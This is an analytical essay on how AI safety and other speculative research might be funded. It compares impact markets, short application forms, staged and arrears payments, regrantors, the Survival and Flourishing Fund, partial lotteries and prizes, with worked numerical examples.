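The study covers industrial companies and their parents, so its figures are weak evidence about venture capital. But the same incentive would affect an investor who could choose between Chen's portfolios. Suppose each project costs the investor 1 unit, and the investor collects the full value of every success. The first portfolio would earn 900 units and the second 1,900, so the investor would prefer the second. Yet before project costs, the first leaves the world 600 units better off and the second leaves it 1,000 units worse off.

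Kaufman's distinction is therefore between what an investor has to count and what a donor ought to count. Society relies on regulators, courts and taxes to make companies pay for some of the harm they do. These work reasonably well for a chemical leak, where an inspector can find the source and a court can estimate the damage. They would be of little use against a research paper that shortened the time available to prepare for dangerous AI by a month, so the funder's judgement may be the only check in such cases.

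### Credit and blame

Even a funder that wants to count every benefit and harm acts through staff, whose own interests may conflict with that aim. Unlike a partner in a venture firm, a grantmaker who funds a great success gets no share of its value, and may get little credit because years can pass before anyone recognises it. But if a grant causes a scandal, people will ask who approved it.

Nobody can blame a grantmaker for the failure of a project that never started. Rejected applicants may complain, but they can't prove what they would have found. Chen wrote that a high average and few bad grants might be better for fundraising, even if they were worse for impact. A fund that depends on many donors is probably under more pressure to avoid bad grants than a foundation with one committed donor, because a single embarrassing grant is easy to cite in an argument about whether to give.

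A grantmaker who minds visible harm more than lost benefit can adopt a screening rule that makes the portfolio worse. Suppose the grantmaker minds a unit of visible harm three times as much as a unit of lost benefit. In Chen's first portfolio, the screen prevents 300 units of harm, which feel like 900, and loses 500 units of benefit. The grantmaker therefore adopts the screen, and the portfolio's total falls from 600 to 400.

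Harm that nobody notices has the opposite effect. If the harms in the second portfolio consist of crowding out and slightly faster AI development, the grantmaker might give them only a tenth of their true weight. Preventing 2,250 units of harm would then seem worth only 225, too little to justify losing 1,000 units of benefit, so the grantmaker would skip the screen and the total would stay at −1,000. A funder can thus be too cautious about eccentric people but not cautious enough about respectable organisations that draw researchers away from better work.

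A further difficulty with the OpenAI grant was that the people best placed to judge whether it would speed up AI were also close to the people who would receive it. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. The disclosure does not show that these ties affected the decision.

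### Impact markets

An impact market, as described in Scott Alexander's *Impact Markets* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), would give investors a financial share in a charity's success. Suppose a project to end malaria in Senegal needs $1 million and would do $5 million worth of good. The founder sells shares in the project to profit-seeking investors for $1 million. If it works, a foundation buys the shares for $5 million and the investors make a $4 million profit. If it fails, they lose their money.

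The foundation only has to judge which projects worked, which is usually easier than predicting which ones will. In Alexander's example, a quarter of malaria projects succeed. A foundation choosing for itself would have to fund four of them, for $4 million, to get one success on average. An investor who can pick a winner half the time needs to fund only two, for $2 million. Both sides gain if the foundation buys the successful project's shares for between $2 million and $4 million. Investors would also have a reason to look for good projects that other funders had wrongly rejected.

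But investors in an impact market, like equity investors, can lose no more than they put in. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, by Ofer (a forum user) and Owen Cotton-Barratt, centres its objection on this limit. Shares in a project that did terrible harm are worth nothing, the same as shares in one that had no effect, so investors might pay well for a project that they all expected to do more harm than good.

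Alexander illustrates this by adding to the malaria project a 25% chance of giving people cancer, which would do $100 million of harm. On average the project then does about $20 million more harm than good, so a sensible charity would refuse it. An investor who stakes $1 million has a 75% chance of receiving $5 million and otherwise gets nothing, for an average return of $3.75 million. The investor's expected profit would be the same if the possible harm were $100 billion.

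One can reply that ordinary business works this way too. Alexander answers that many businesses do make the world worse, and that charities should hold themselves to a higher standard because their purpose is to improve it. Impact markets may also suffer from adverse selection. Ordinary funders did not support the projects that exist only because of an impact market, so the market may attract a disproportionate share of those they rejected as dangerous.

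The simplest remedy is for the eventual buyer to pay no more than the project's expected value when it began. That value is negative for the malaria project with the cancer risk, so a buyer who followed the rule would refuse to pay even if the project had turned out well, and investors who expected this would not fund it. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubt that buyers would follow the rule, because "Buy impact that you like" is much easier to explain and anybody with money can become a buyer. Buyers who know that a project succeeded are also likely to underestimate how dangerous it was at the start.

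One careless buyer may be enough to get a dangerous project funded, because the price depends on whoever will pay most. In Alexander's example, investors would expect to break even if they thought there was a 27% chance that somebody would eventually pay $5 million for a successful result. This resembles the unilateralist's curse among ordinary funders but is worse, because an ordinary funder has to misjudge a dangerous project in advance, while a buyer in an impact market only has to see that it happened to end well.

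People who commented on the objection suggested several ways to make investors pay for harm. One was collateral, a deposit that a judge could destroy if a project turned out to be harmful. Investors in the malaria project expect a profit of $2.75 million and would have a 25% chance of losing the deposit, so it would have to exceed $11 million to deter them. Few people with a $1 million project could raise that, however good the project was. The commenter who proposed collateral would start with small deposits and raise them slowly until harmful projects became rare enough. That might work for minor harms, but it would be a bad approach to catastrophic ones, because a catastrophe could happen while the deposits were still too small to prevent it.

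Another suggestion was to require insurance against the whole cost of any harm, with a trusted panel deciding afterwards how much harm a project had done. A 25% chance of $100 million in damage would cost at least $25 million to insure, far more than investors could hope to earn. The requirement would therefore stop the project, and it would leave predicting harm to insurers, who have money at stake. But the founder would need to buy the insurance at the start, and the insurer would have to be able to pay for the full damage. An insurer that could pay out only $10 million might charge as little as $2.5 million. Investors could then expect a profit of $250,000, because the insurer's losses would be limited too.

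Betting against harmful projects would not help. Suppose shares in a dangerous project have a 10% chance of being worth $1 million and are otherwise worthless. They are worth $100,000 to a trader, and anyone who sells them for less because the project is dangerous will lose money on average. The market could refuse to list such projects, but its staff would have to predict harm, much as grantmakers do now. Alexander thinks that spotting a possible disaster is at least somewhat easier than predicting success.

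The team building the market replied that it had spent most of June 2021 to March 2022 thinking about what could go wrong. It pointed out that prizes and ordinary financial markets already reward success without penalizing harm, and that nobody can stop a rich person from rewarding past work. These points are fair for a small prize fund but less convincing for a market meant to attract far more money than existing grantmakers control, since more money would also reach more harmful projects. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt also noted that the market's founders would face a one-sided bet themselves if they could later sell credit for creating it, and wanted donors to pay for that work only in advance.

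A small trial in 2023 tested whether investors could choose well, but not whether they would fund something harmful. According to Astral Codex Ten, investors put $33,220 into 18 forecasting projects, and the organisers promised at least $20,000 to buy the results. The best investment was $300 for a university course in Maryland that expected about 10 students and got 60. The judges valued it at $7,500. No other project made a profit at the judges' prices, but two did after the organisers decided to pay extra for them.

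The judges valued the projects at between $21,125 and $31,125 in total, less than the investors had paid. The largest investment, $8,000, went to subsidise betting markets that the judges didn't much want. Nobody bought shares in a news site about forecasts, which its founder had priced at $20,000. He built it anyway, and the judges thought it was worth $6,000. Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10. The trial had 18 projects and a single group of buyers, so we can't tell from it how a larger market would perform.

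In the trial, the judges had to value an unfinished project to create an impact market for investigative journalism in India. One judge would have paid $50,000, but the median valuation was $1,000. Alexander admitted that the judges had been forced to predict the project's future, which the market was supposed to make unnecessary. He offered to let its investors wait for a later valuation, but investors in AI safety theory might have to wait a very long time.

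Manifund set out to create impact markets but has concluded that they are too complicated to be worthwhile on a small scale. It now suggests that more safety projects could become ordinary companies. Early funders would buy shares, and large foundations would later pay the company for good work or invest at a higher price. This would be much easier to organise, because company law already settles who owns what. It would also mean that early funders, like other shareholders, could lose no more than they invested, so they could profit from a safety company that grew quickly even if its research made AI more dangerous.

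## Grant designs that change who applies and what is lost

Impact markets are meant to improve funding by changing when donors pay and who bears the risk of failure. A funder can change both more simply by shortening its application form, holding back part of the money, letting other people choose the recipients, drawing names at random or paying only for finished work.

### Short first-stage forms

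Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began its 2025 call for technical safety research with a 300-word expression of interest. It expected to answer each one within two weeks, and asked for a research plan, timeline and budget only from people it wanted to investigate further. For a small grant, those documents and a short video call would probably be enough. It urged people to apply even if they were unsure they would accept the money. For example, an academic could ask for funds to start a laboratory while still considering a job in industry.

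A long application form is most likely to deter people with such alternatives. As before, applying makes sense if the chance of winning exceeds the value of the time spent applying divided by how much more the grant is worth than the applicant's alternative. The table compares two researchers, one with a company job offer and one without.

| Researcher | Value of an hour | Grant's worth beyond outside option | Chance needed for a 2-hour form | Chance needed for a 40-hour form |
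|---|---|---|---|---|
| No company offer | $50 | $50,000 | 0.2% | 4% |
| Company offer | $100 | $5,000 | 4% | 80% |

The 40-hour form barely discourages the first researcher, but the second won't apply unless success is nearly certain. A short form brings the second researcher back only if the later stages are short too. If the funder shortlists this researcher and then asks for a 40-hour proposal, it is still worth writing only if the chance of winning at that point is at least 80%. For a 10-hour proposal, a 20% chance would be enough.

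A two-stage application also saves applicants a lot of time. If the Alignment Project's first form took 2 hours and its full proposal took 40, its 800 applicants, including 101 finalists, spent about 5,600 hours in total. If all of them had written full proposals, they would have spent 32,000 hours.

But short forms also produce more false negatives. A familiar idea fits into 300 words, but an unfamiliar one may need that many just to explain the question, so a hurried reader is likely to rely on the applicant's name and employer instead. AISI's *How to apply* (2025) scheduled the first-stage results one week after the deadline. Staff could start reading earlier, but if most of the 800 applications arrived near the deadline, they had to judge more than 100 a day. Language models have increased the number of applications by making short forms almost effortless to fill in.

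Allowing appeals could rescue some good projects that a quick review misses. Carnehl and colleagues describe a model in which the funder does best by telling applicants the result of a quick first review and offering a thorough one to anyone who appeals. In the model, weak applicants gain nothing by appealing because the thorough review would expose them. In speculative research, even a thorough review is noisy, so some weak applicants would appeal in the hope of a lucky score.

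The European Research Council discourages weak applications more harshly, by barring some of the people it rejects early from applying for the same grant for two years. In a model by Yaron Azrieli, summarised by Carnehl and colleagues, such a ban leads researchers who expect to have a better project soon to hold back a weak one. The average applicant improves, but the funder has to go further down its ranking to spend the budget, so it may be no better off. In AI safety, where a fund can close or cancel its next round, a two-year ban could amount to a permanent one. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, gave applicants three extra months to resubmit if it had asked them to revise their expressions of interest.

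### Staged funding

Staged funding limits what a funder loses on projects that fail. Suppose a funder has 100 projects that would each cost $200,000 to complete, of which five would produce $5 million of benefit each and the others nothing. The funder can pay for everything at the start, or pay each project $50,000, review its progress and continue only the promising ones. The table assumes that after the review, the funder continues 4 of the 5 good projects and 19 of the other 95.

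| | Paid in full at the start | Paid in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Projects completed | 100 | 23 |
| Total cost | $20 million | $8.45 million |
| Benefit | $25 million | $20 million |
| Net gain | $5 million | $11.55 million |

Stopping early gives up $5 million of benefit but saves more than $10 million in costs. In *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue more generally that when most ventures fail completely and a few succeed hugely, investors can only tell them apart through a sequence of investments.

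The gain depends on the midway review. If the funder continued a fifth of the projects at random, it would complete one good project and lose $3 million. Staging can also do worse than paying in full when successes are extremely valuable. If each success were worth $50 million, paying in full would gain $230 million and staging only about $192 million, because the review stops one good project. But that comparison assumes the funder doesn't spend the money staging saves. With the full $20 million, a staged fund could start about 237 projects and complete nine or ten good ones instead of five, as long as the additional applicants were as good as the first 100. Staging therefore suits a funder with more good applicants than money much better than a rich funder with few good applicants.

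The prospect of a second payment also gives grantees a reason to work. Carnehl and colleagues present a model by Maurer and Scotchmer in which the funder supports every first-time applicant and afterwards only those who did the work. Let *v* be what a grant is worth to the researcher, *κ* the cost to them of doing the work, *λ* the chance that they have a fundable idea in any later period, and *r* the rate at which they discount the future. Someone who takes the money and does nothing gets *v* once. Someone who works gets *v* − *κ* now and can expect later grants worth (*λ*/*r*)(*v* − *κ*). Working is the better choice if

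*λ* ≥ *rκ*/(*v* − *κ*)

With *v* at $50,000, *κ* at $30,000 and *r* at 10%, a researcher works if they expect a fundable idea at least 15% of the time. If *r* is 50%, that threshold rises to 75%, and only the most confident researchers work for the sake of renewal. Discount rates may well be high in AI safety, because funds come and go and some researchers expect advanced AI to upend their field within a few years. The model also assumes that the funder can tell who worked, which is hard when honest work usually produces nothing visible.

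Venture investors have relied more on small first payments as startups have become cheaper to launch. *Cost of experimentation and the evolution of venture capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) calls this approach "spray and pray", in which investors put a little money into more companies, supervise them lightly and abandon them more often. An earlier draft, *Entrepreneurship and the Cost of Experimentation* (2013), reports that these companies tended to have young and unproven founders. Paying in stages can therefore bring in newcomers whom no investor would trust with a large sum, and a safety fund could do the same.

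It also changed which ideas got money. Ewens and colleagues found a disproportionate rise in innovations whose prospects investors could learn quickly and cheaply, and a smaller share for complex technologies, where early experiments cost more and investors learn less from them. In AI safety, a new optimiser can be tested on a small model within months, but no such test exists for a theory of acausal interactions. Staging would probably move money from such theories to projects that can be tested quickly, whatever their merits.

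Researchers would also adapt to a six-month review by choosing safer projects. A researcher might have to choose between a safe project, with an 80% chance of a result worth $300,000 within six months, and a risky one, with a 10% chance of a result worth $10 million. The risky project is worth about four times as much on average, but anyone who needs a result at the review will choose the safe one. Carnehl and colleagues cite a 2011 model by Manso in which a funder that wants risky work has to tolerate early failure and reward long-term success. They also describe a design for projects with an intermediate step that the funder can't verify. It sets a flexible first deadline and a strict second one, so a theorist who is late with a lemma would not lose the grant at the first deadline.

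Longer grants may do little to encourage riskier projects among independent safety researchers. In the hypothetical choices that professors made for *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, longer grants reduced everyone's focus on speed, but they encouraged riskier projects only among professors with long-term job security, which independent safety researchers lack. The effects were small: a grant 15% smaller and 30% longer than the NIH's standard one would change the probability of choosing a given strategy by about one percentage point.

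Staging reduces waste much more than it reduces harm. A funder can withhold the second payment, but it cannot take back a dangerous method the grantee has already published or repair the damage from a clumsy meeting with officials. Suppose the 100 projects would together do $10 million of harm, $7 million of it in the first stage. Even a perfect review after that stage could prevent only the remaining $3 million. If the funder used its savings to start 237 projects instead of 100, the first-stage harm would rise to about $16.6 million. Small first grants with light supervision can thus make a portfolio cheaper but more dangerous, so any check for serious harm has to come before the first payment.

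### Payment in arrears

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) holds back even more of each grant. Its Alignment Project pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they submit a milestone report, and AISI will consider one advance payment only in exceptional circumstances. The Challenge Fund, a separate programme that offers universities and nonprofits £50,000 to £200,000, has the same terms, according to AISI's *Grants*.

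These terms are a good defence against opportunists. Someone who planned to take the grant and do nothing would have to invent progress every month, and AISI could stop paying after the first bad report. In a model by Carnehl and colleagues, inspections at fixed intervals, like these reports, are the best way to keep a researcher working towards a breakthrough. Random inspections are better when the work is meant to prevent a breakdown, which suggests that a funder worried about accidents should add some unannounced checks.

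Paying late also selects for applicants who already have money. A team that spends £25,000 a month, and receives each payment a month after the period it covers, needs £50,000 of its own before the first payment arrives. A university can easily cover that, but a new organisation or an independent researcher without savings often can't, even though the Alignment Project is open to both. Paying late lowers the loss floor to a month or two of costs, but the funder may never hear from the people it excludes. AISI has not published how many applicants asked for money in advance.

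The payment terms work against another of the Challenge Fund's aims, which is to fund research that would not happen without its grant. Applicants who can pay their own costs for two months are more likely to be able to do the work anyway. Advancing two months' costs to anyone who needs it would remove most of the problem and put little money at risk. AISI can also provide computing credits, which grantees do not have to pay for first.

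Milestones tend to suit engineering projects better than theoretical ones. An engineer can promise a working tool by March, but a theorist who finds in January that the original question was confused should probably abandon the plan. A milestone such as "report what you tried and why it failed" would let the theorist change course and still get paid.

### Regrantors and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

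A regrantor who has worked with a researcher may already know whether that person finishes projects, and can offer $15,000 after one conversation. Applying takes such researchers almost no effort. Quick decisions also help because a job offer may expire before an annual round ends. In *reflections on my time on the long term future fund*, a former chair of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) recalls replacing three fixed rounds a year with applications at any time. The chair guesses that this helped considerably by bringing in projects that other funders could not reach.

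Regrantors have local knowledge only about people they know. If a field of 1,000 researchers has 10 outliers and a regrantor knows 100 people, including 2 of the 10, the regrantor would miss the other 8 even with perfect judgement. Ten regrantors who know the same 100 people would miss the same 8. Favouritism adds to the loss. A regrantor who gives 3 of 10 equal grants to friends whose projects are half as good as the alternatives loses 15% of the value on average, and far more if one of the displaced projects was an outlier. Manifund's evidence that its regrantors choose well comes largely from what bigger funders later supported, and those funders may know the same people.

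The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) combines trusted individuals with an open call, but its application form is an ordeal that nobody would design on purpose. In a conversation with Oliver Habryka that Chen published, Chen called it the most complicated application he had ever seen. Applicants have to enter answers in three places, and Habryka said that they can lose the grant if they forget something. They also have to explain why they need money quickly, even if they don't, because nearly every project in the main round holds a Speculation Grant. Habryka helped build SFF's process and was planning a rival platform, so he had a reason to emphasise its faults, but Chen was speaking from his experience as an applicant. A form like this favours people who have completed it before or can ask someone who has.

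Fast grants also help only as long as the funder keeps making them. According to Habryka, SFF stopped Speculation Grants to advocacy groups partway through a round, when about 25 organisations were expecting them. He guessed that this delayed $3 million to $10 million in funding. Groups with savings could wait for the main round, but those without had planned around money that did not come.

SFF's evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, can gain by hiding how much they like a project. For example, two recommenders might have $1 million each and both like project X best, which needs $1 million, but have different second choices. If both are honest, they split the cost of X and each gives the remaining half million to their second choice. If only one hides their enthusiasm for X, the other pays for all of it, and the one who hid it can spend the full million on their second choice. If both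 hide it, X gets nothing. Habryka thinks this is a good reason for the donor to decide last, after reading the recommenders' reasoning and looking for this kind of gaming.

Applicants adapt as well. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls seeing few great opportunities when he first served as a recommender in 2021. He came away thinking that the round, which distributed $9.6 million, rewarded organisations for asking for a lot of money. By default, the software had the value of each extra dollar fall in a straight line from the first dollar to the last the group could use. If a recommender stopped funding once a dollar was worth half as much as the first, a group that could use $100,000 would get $50,000 and an equally good group that could use $1 million would get $500,000. Recommenders could adjust the curve, but Mowshowitz thought they did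 so far too little.

He also thought it helped applicants to have a familiar explanation of how their work would do good, to know insiders but not so well that the insiders had to withdraw from the decision, and to avoid anything that made people uncomfortable. Recommenders had little time and relied on impressions they already had. They tended to see a group with several small, concrete achievements as competent and to be suspicious of one that had tried a few moonshots and failed. Applicants who understood this would become larger, safer and better connected, which is nearly the opposite of what a funder of speculative research wants.

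Mowshowitz openly criticizes the effective altruism movement, and his account is one person's view of one round. Money was unusually plentiful in 2021, so a project mainly had to look better than leaving the money unspent. When he served as a recommender a second time, he saw many great opportunities, so applicants presumably had to do more than pass a series of filters.

In 2021, one enthusiastic recommender could be enough for SFF to fund a project, so it made no difference whether the others found the project dull or dangerous. Mowshowitz suggested letting recommenders enter negative values, so that everyone could see a warning before SFF made the grant. SFF's outside panel on disputed grants now does something similar.

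### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers accept the outstanding proposals, reject the poor ones and draw winners at random from the rest. Proponents argue that reviewers can't rank this remaining group, which Nintil calls the messy middle. If the ranking there is mostly noise, a random draw loses little and saves applicants and reviewers time.

One estimate that Nintil cites puts the full cost of peer review, including writing the applications, at 20% to 35% of the money allocated. Gross (2018), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, calculates that the effort wasted on proposals can be comparable to the scientific value of the research a programme supports, especially when few proposals win. If researchers also compete for prestige or promotion, a programme with few awards can set science back. A lottery reduces this waste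 because once a proposal is good enough for the draw, more polishing doesn't raise its chance of being funded. When 40 extra hours at $50 an hour raise the chance of a $50,000 grant from 30% to 40%, they cost $2,000 and add $5,000 in expected funding, so applicants put them in. Applicants have no reason to put in those hours if every proposal in the draw has the same one-in-three chance.

Small safety funds can save applicants less time, because their forms are shorter. But if the head of a seven-person laboratory spends half their time on proposals, the laboratory loses about 7% of its working hours, while an independent researcher who does the same loses half.

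The main objection to a lottery is that it attracts people with weaker projects, because the funder is deliberately adding noise to the selection. It may also discourage applicants from improving their projects. Carnehl and colleagues describe a model in which applicants can invest in the merit of a proposal and the funder wants only exceptional ones. In that model, the funder does best by setting a bar higher than it would otherwise like and rejecting everyone below it, without leaving anything to chance. Myers argues that the effort a lottery saves may include work that would have improved the research.

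Carnehl and colleagues also discuss a model by Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman that does include a lottery. The funder has one grant and asks applicants to state their own merit. If anyone claims to be above a threshold, the funder checks the highest claim and awards the grant if it is true. If nobody does, the funder chooses an applicant at random. The threshold rises with the cost of checking, but the lottery may still be rare. If merit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 and a check costs the equivalent of 18 points of merit, the threshold is 60. With ten applicants, all would fall below 60 less than 1% of the time. The model therefore supports a lottery more as a fallback for a weak round than as a normal way to choose. However, it assumes that a check reveals true merit, which no reviewer of speculative research can guarantee.

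Neither side of this argument has much evidence from practice. Carnehl and colleagues note growing interest in lotteries but report no trial that compares the research produced by lottery winners with the research a panel would have chosen. A safety fund could run a trial cheaply. In the grantmaking.ai round, at least 58 projects had a reviewer's endorsement but received no money, and a draw among projects like these would create two comparable groups. One round would be too small to detect even a large effect, so the fund would have to combine results from several rounds.

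A lottery has two other advantages for speculative research. A proposal that two reviewers love and a third dislikes often loses on its average score, but in a draw it has the same chance as one that everybody mildly likes. And if the funder tells applicants that they reached the draw and lost, the next donor knows they were rejected by chance, which prevents the series of rejections that can follow a single mistaken review. The funder still has to remove dangerous projects before the draw, since they would be as likely to win as any others.

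### Prizes for finished work

A prize moves the risk of failure from the funder to the researcher. If competing for a $500,000 prize takes six months and costs $50,000 in lost pay, researchers will try only if they think their chance of winning is above 10%. The funder benefits from what researchers privately know about their own ideas without reading a proposal, and pays nothing for failed attempts by people who overrated their chances.

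A researcher who would have to turn down $150,000 from a company to compete for the prize needs a 30% chance of winning, which few speculative projects offer. People without savings can't compete, however good their chances. Prizes therefore exclude much the same people as payment in arrears, and for longer.

Prizes work best when everyone can agree on what counts as winning. Carnehl and colleagues cite the Wolfskehl Prize, announced in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles collected it in 1997, after mathematicians had accepted his proof. Some safety problems might suit a prize, such as proving a precisely stated theorem about when training produces a deceptive model. For most safety problems, nobody can yet write the rules, and Carnehl and colleagues think an upfront grant is likely to be the better incentive in such cases. A prize for a successful method would also pay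 nothing for showing that a popular approach cannot work, unless the rules allowed for it.

Prizes may work better than ordinary grants for the most ambitious questions. In a model by Carnehl and Schneider, researchers choose questions too close to existing knowledge, because more distant questions cost more to answer and later researchers get much of the benefit. Grants that make research cheaper lead them to somewhat more novel questions but not to moonshots. For those, a funder may need prizes or grants tied to a particular goal. This result is theoretical, and Carnehl and colleagues know of only two theoretical comparisons of ways to fund research, both highly simplified.

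A large prize could also make researchers hurry. Carnehl and colleagues cite a study of structural biology by Hill and Stein, in which projects with more potential attracted more competition, finished sooner and were of lower quality. Rushed results in that field mostly need correcting later, but an AI safety researcher racing for a prize might skip discussing whether the method is safe to publish. The funder would not know who was working on the problem until somebody claimed the prize. Like the buyer in an impact market, it would pay for success without charging anyone for harm done along the way. A funder could reduce this danger by opening the prize only to researchers who had registered a plan and passed a check for serious risks. It could also pay them a modest salary while they worked, so that people without savings could compete.
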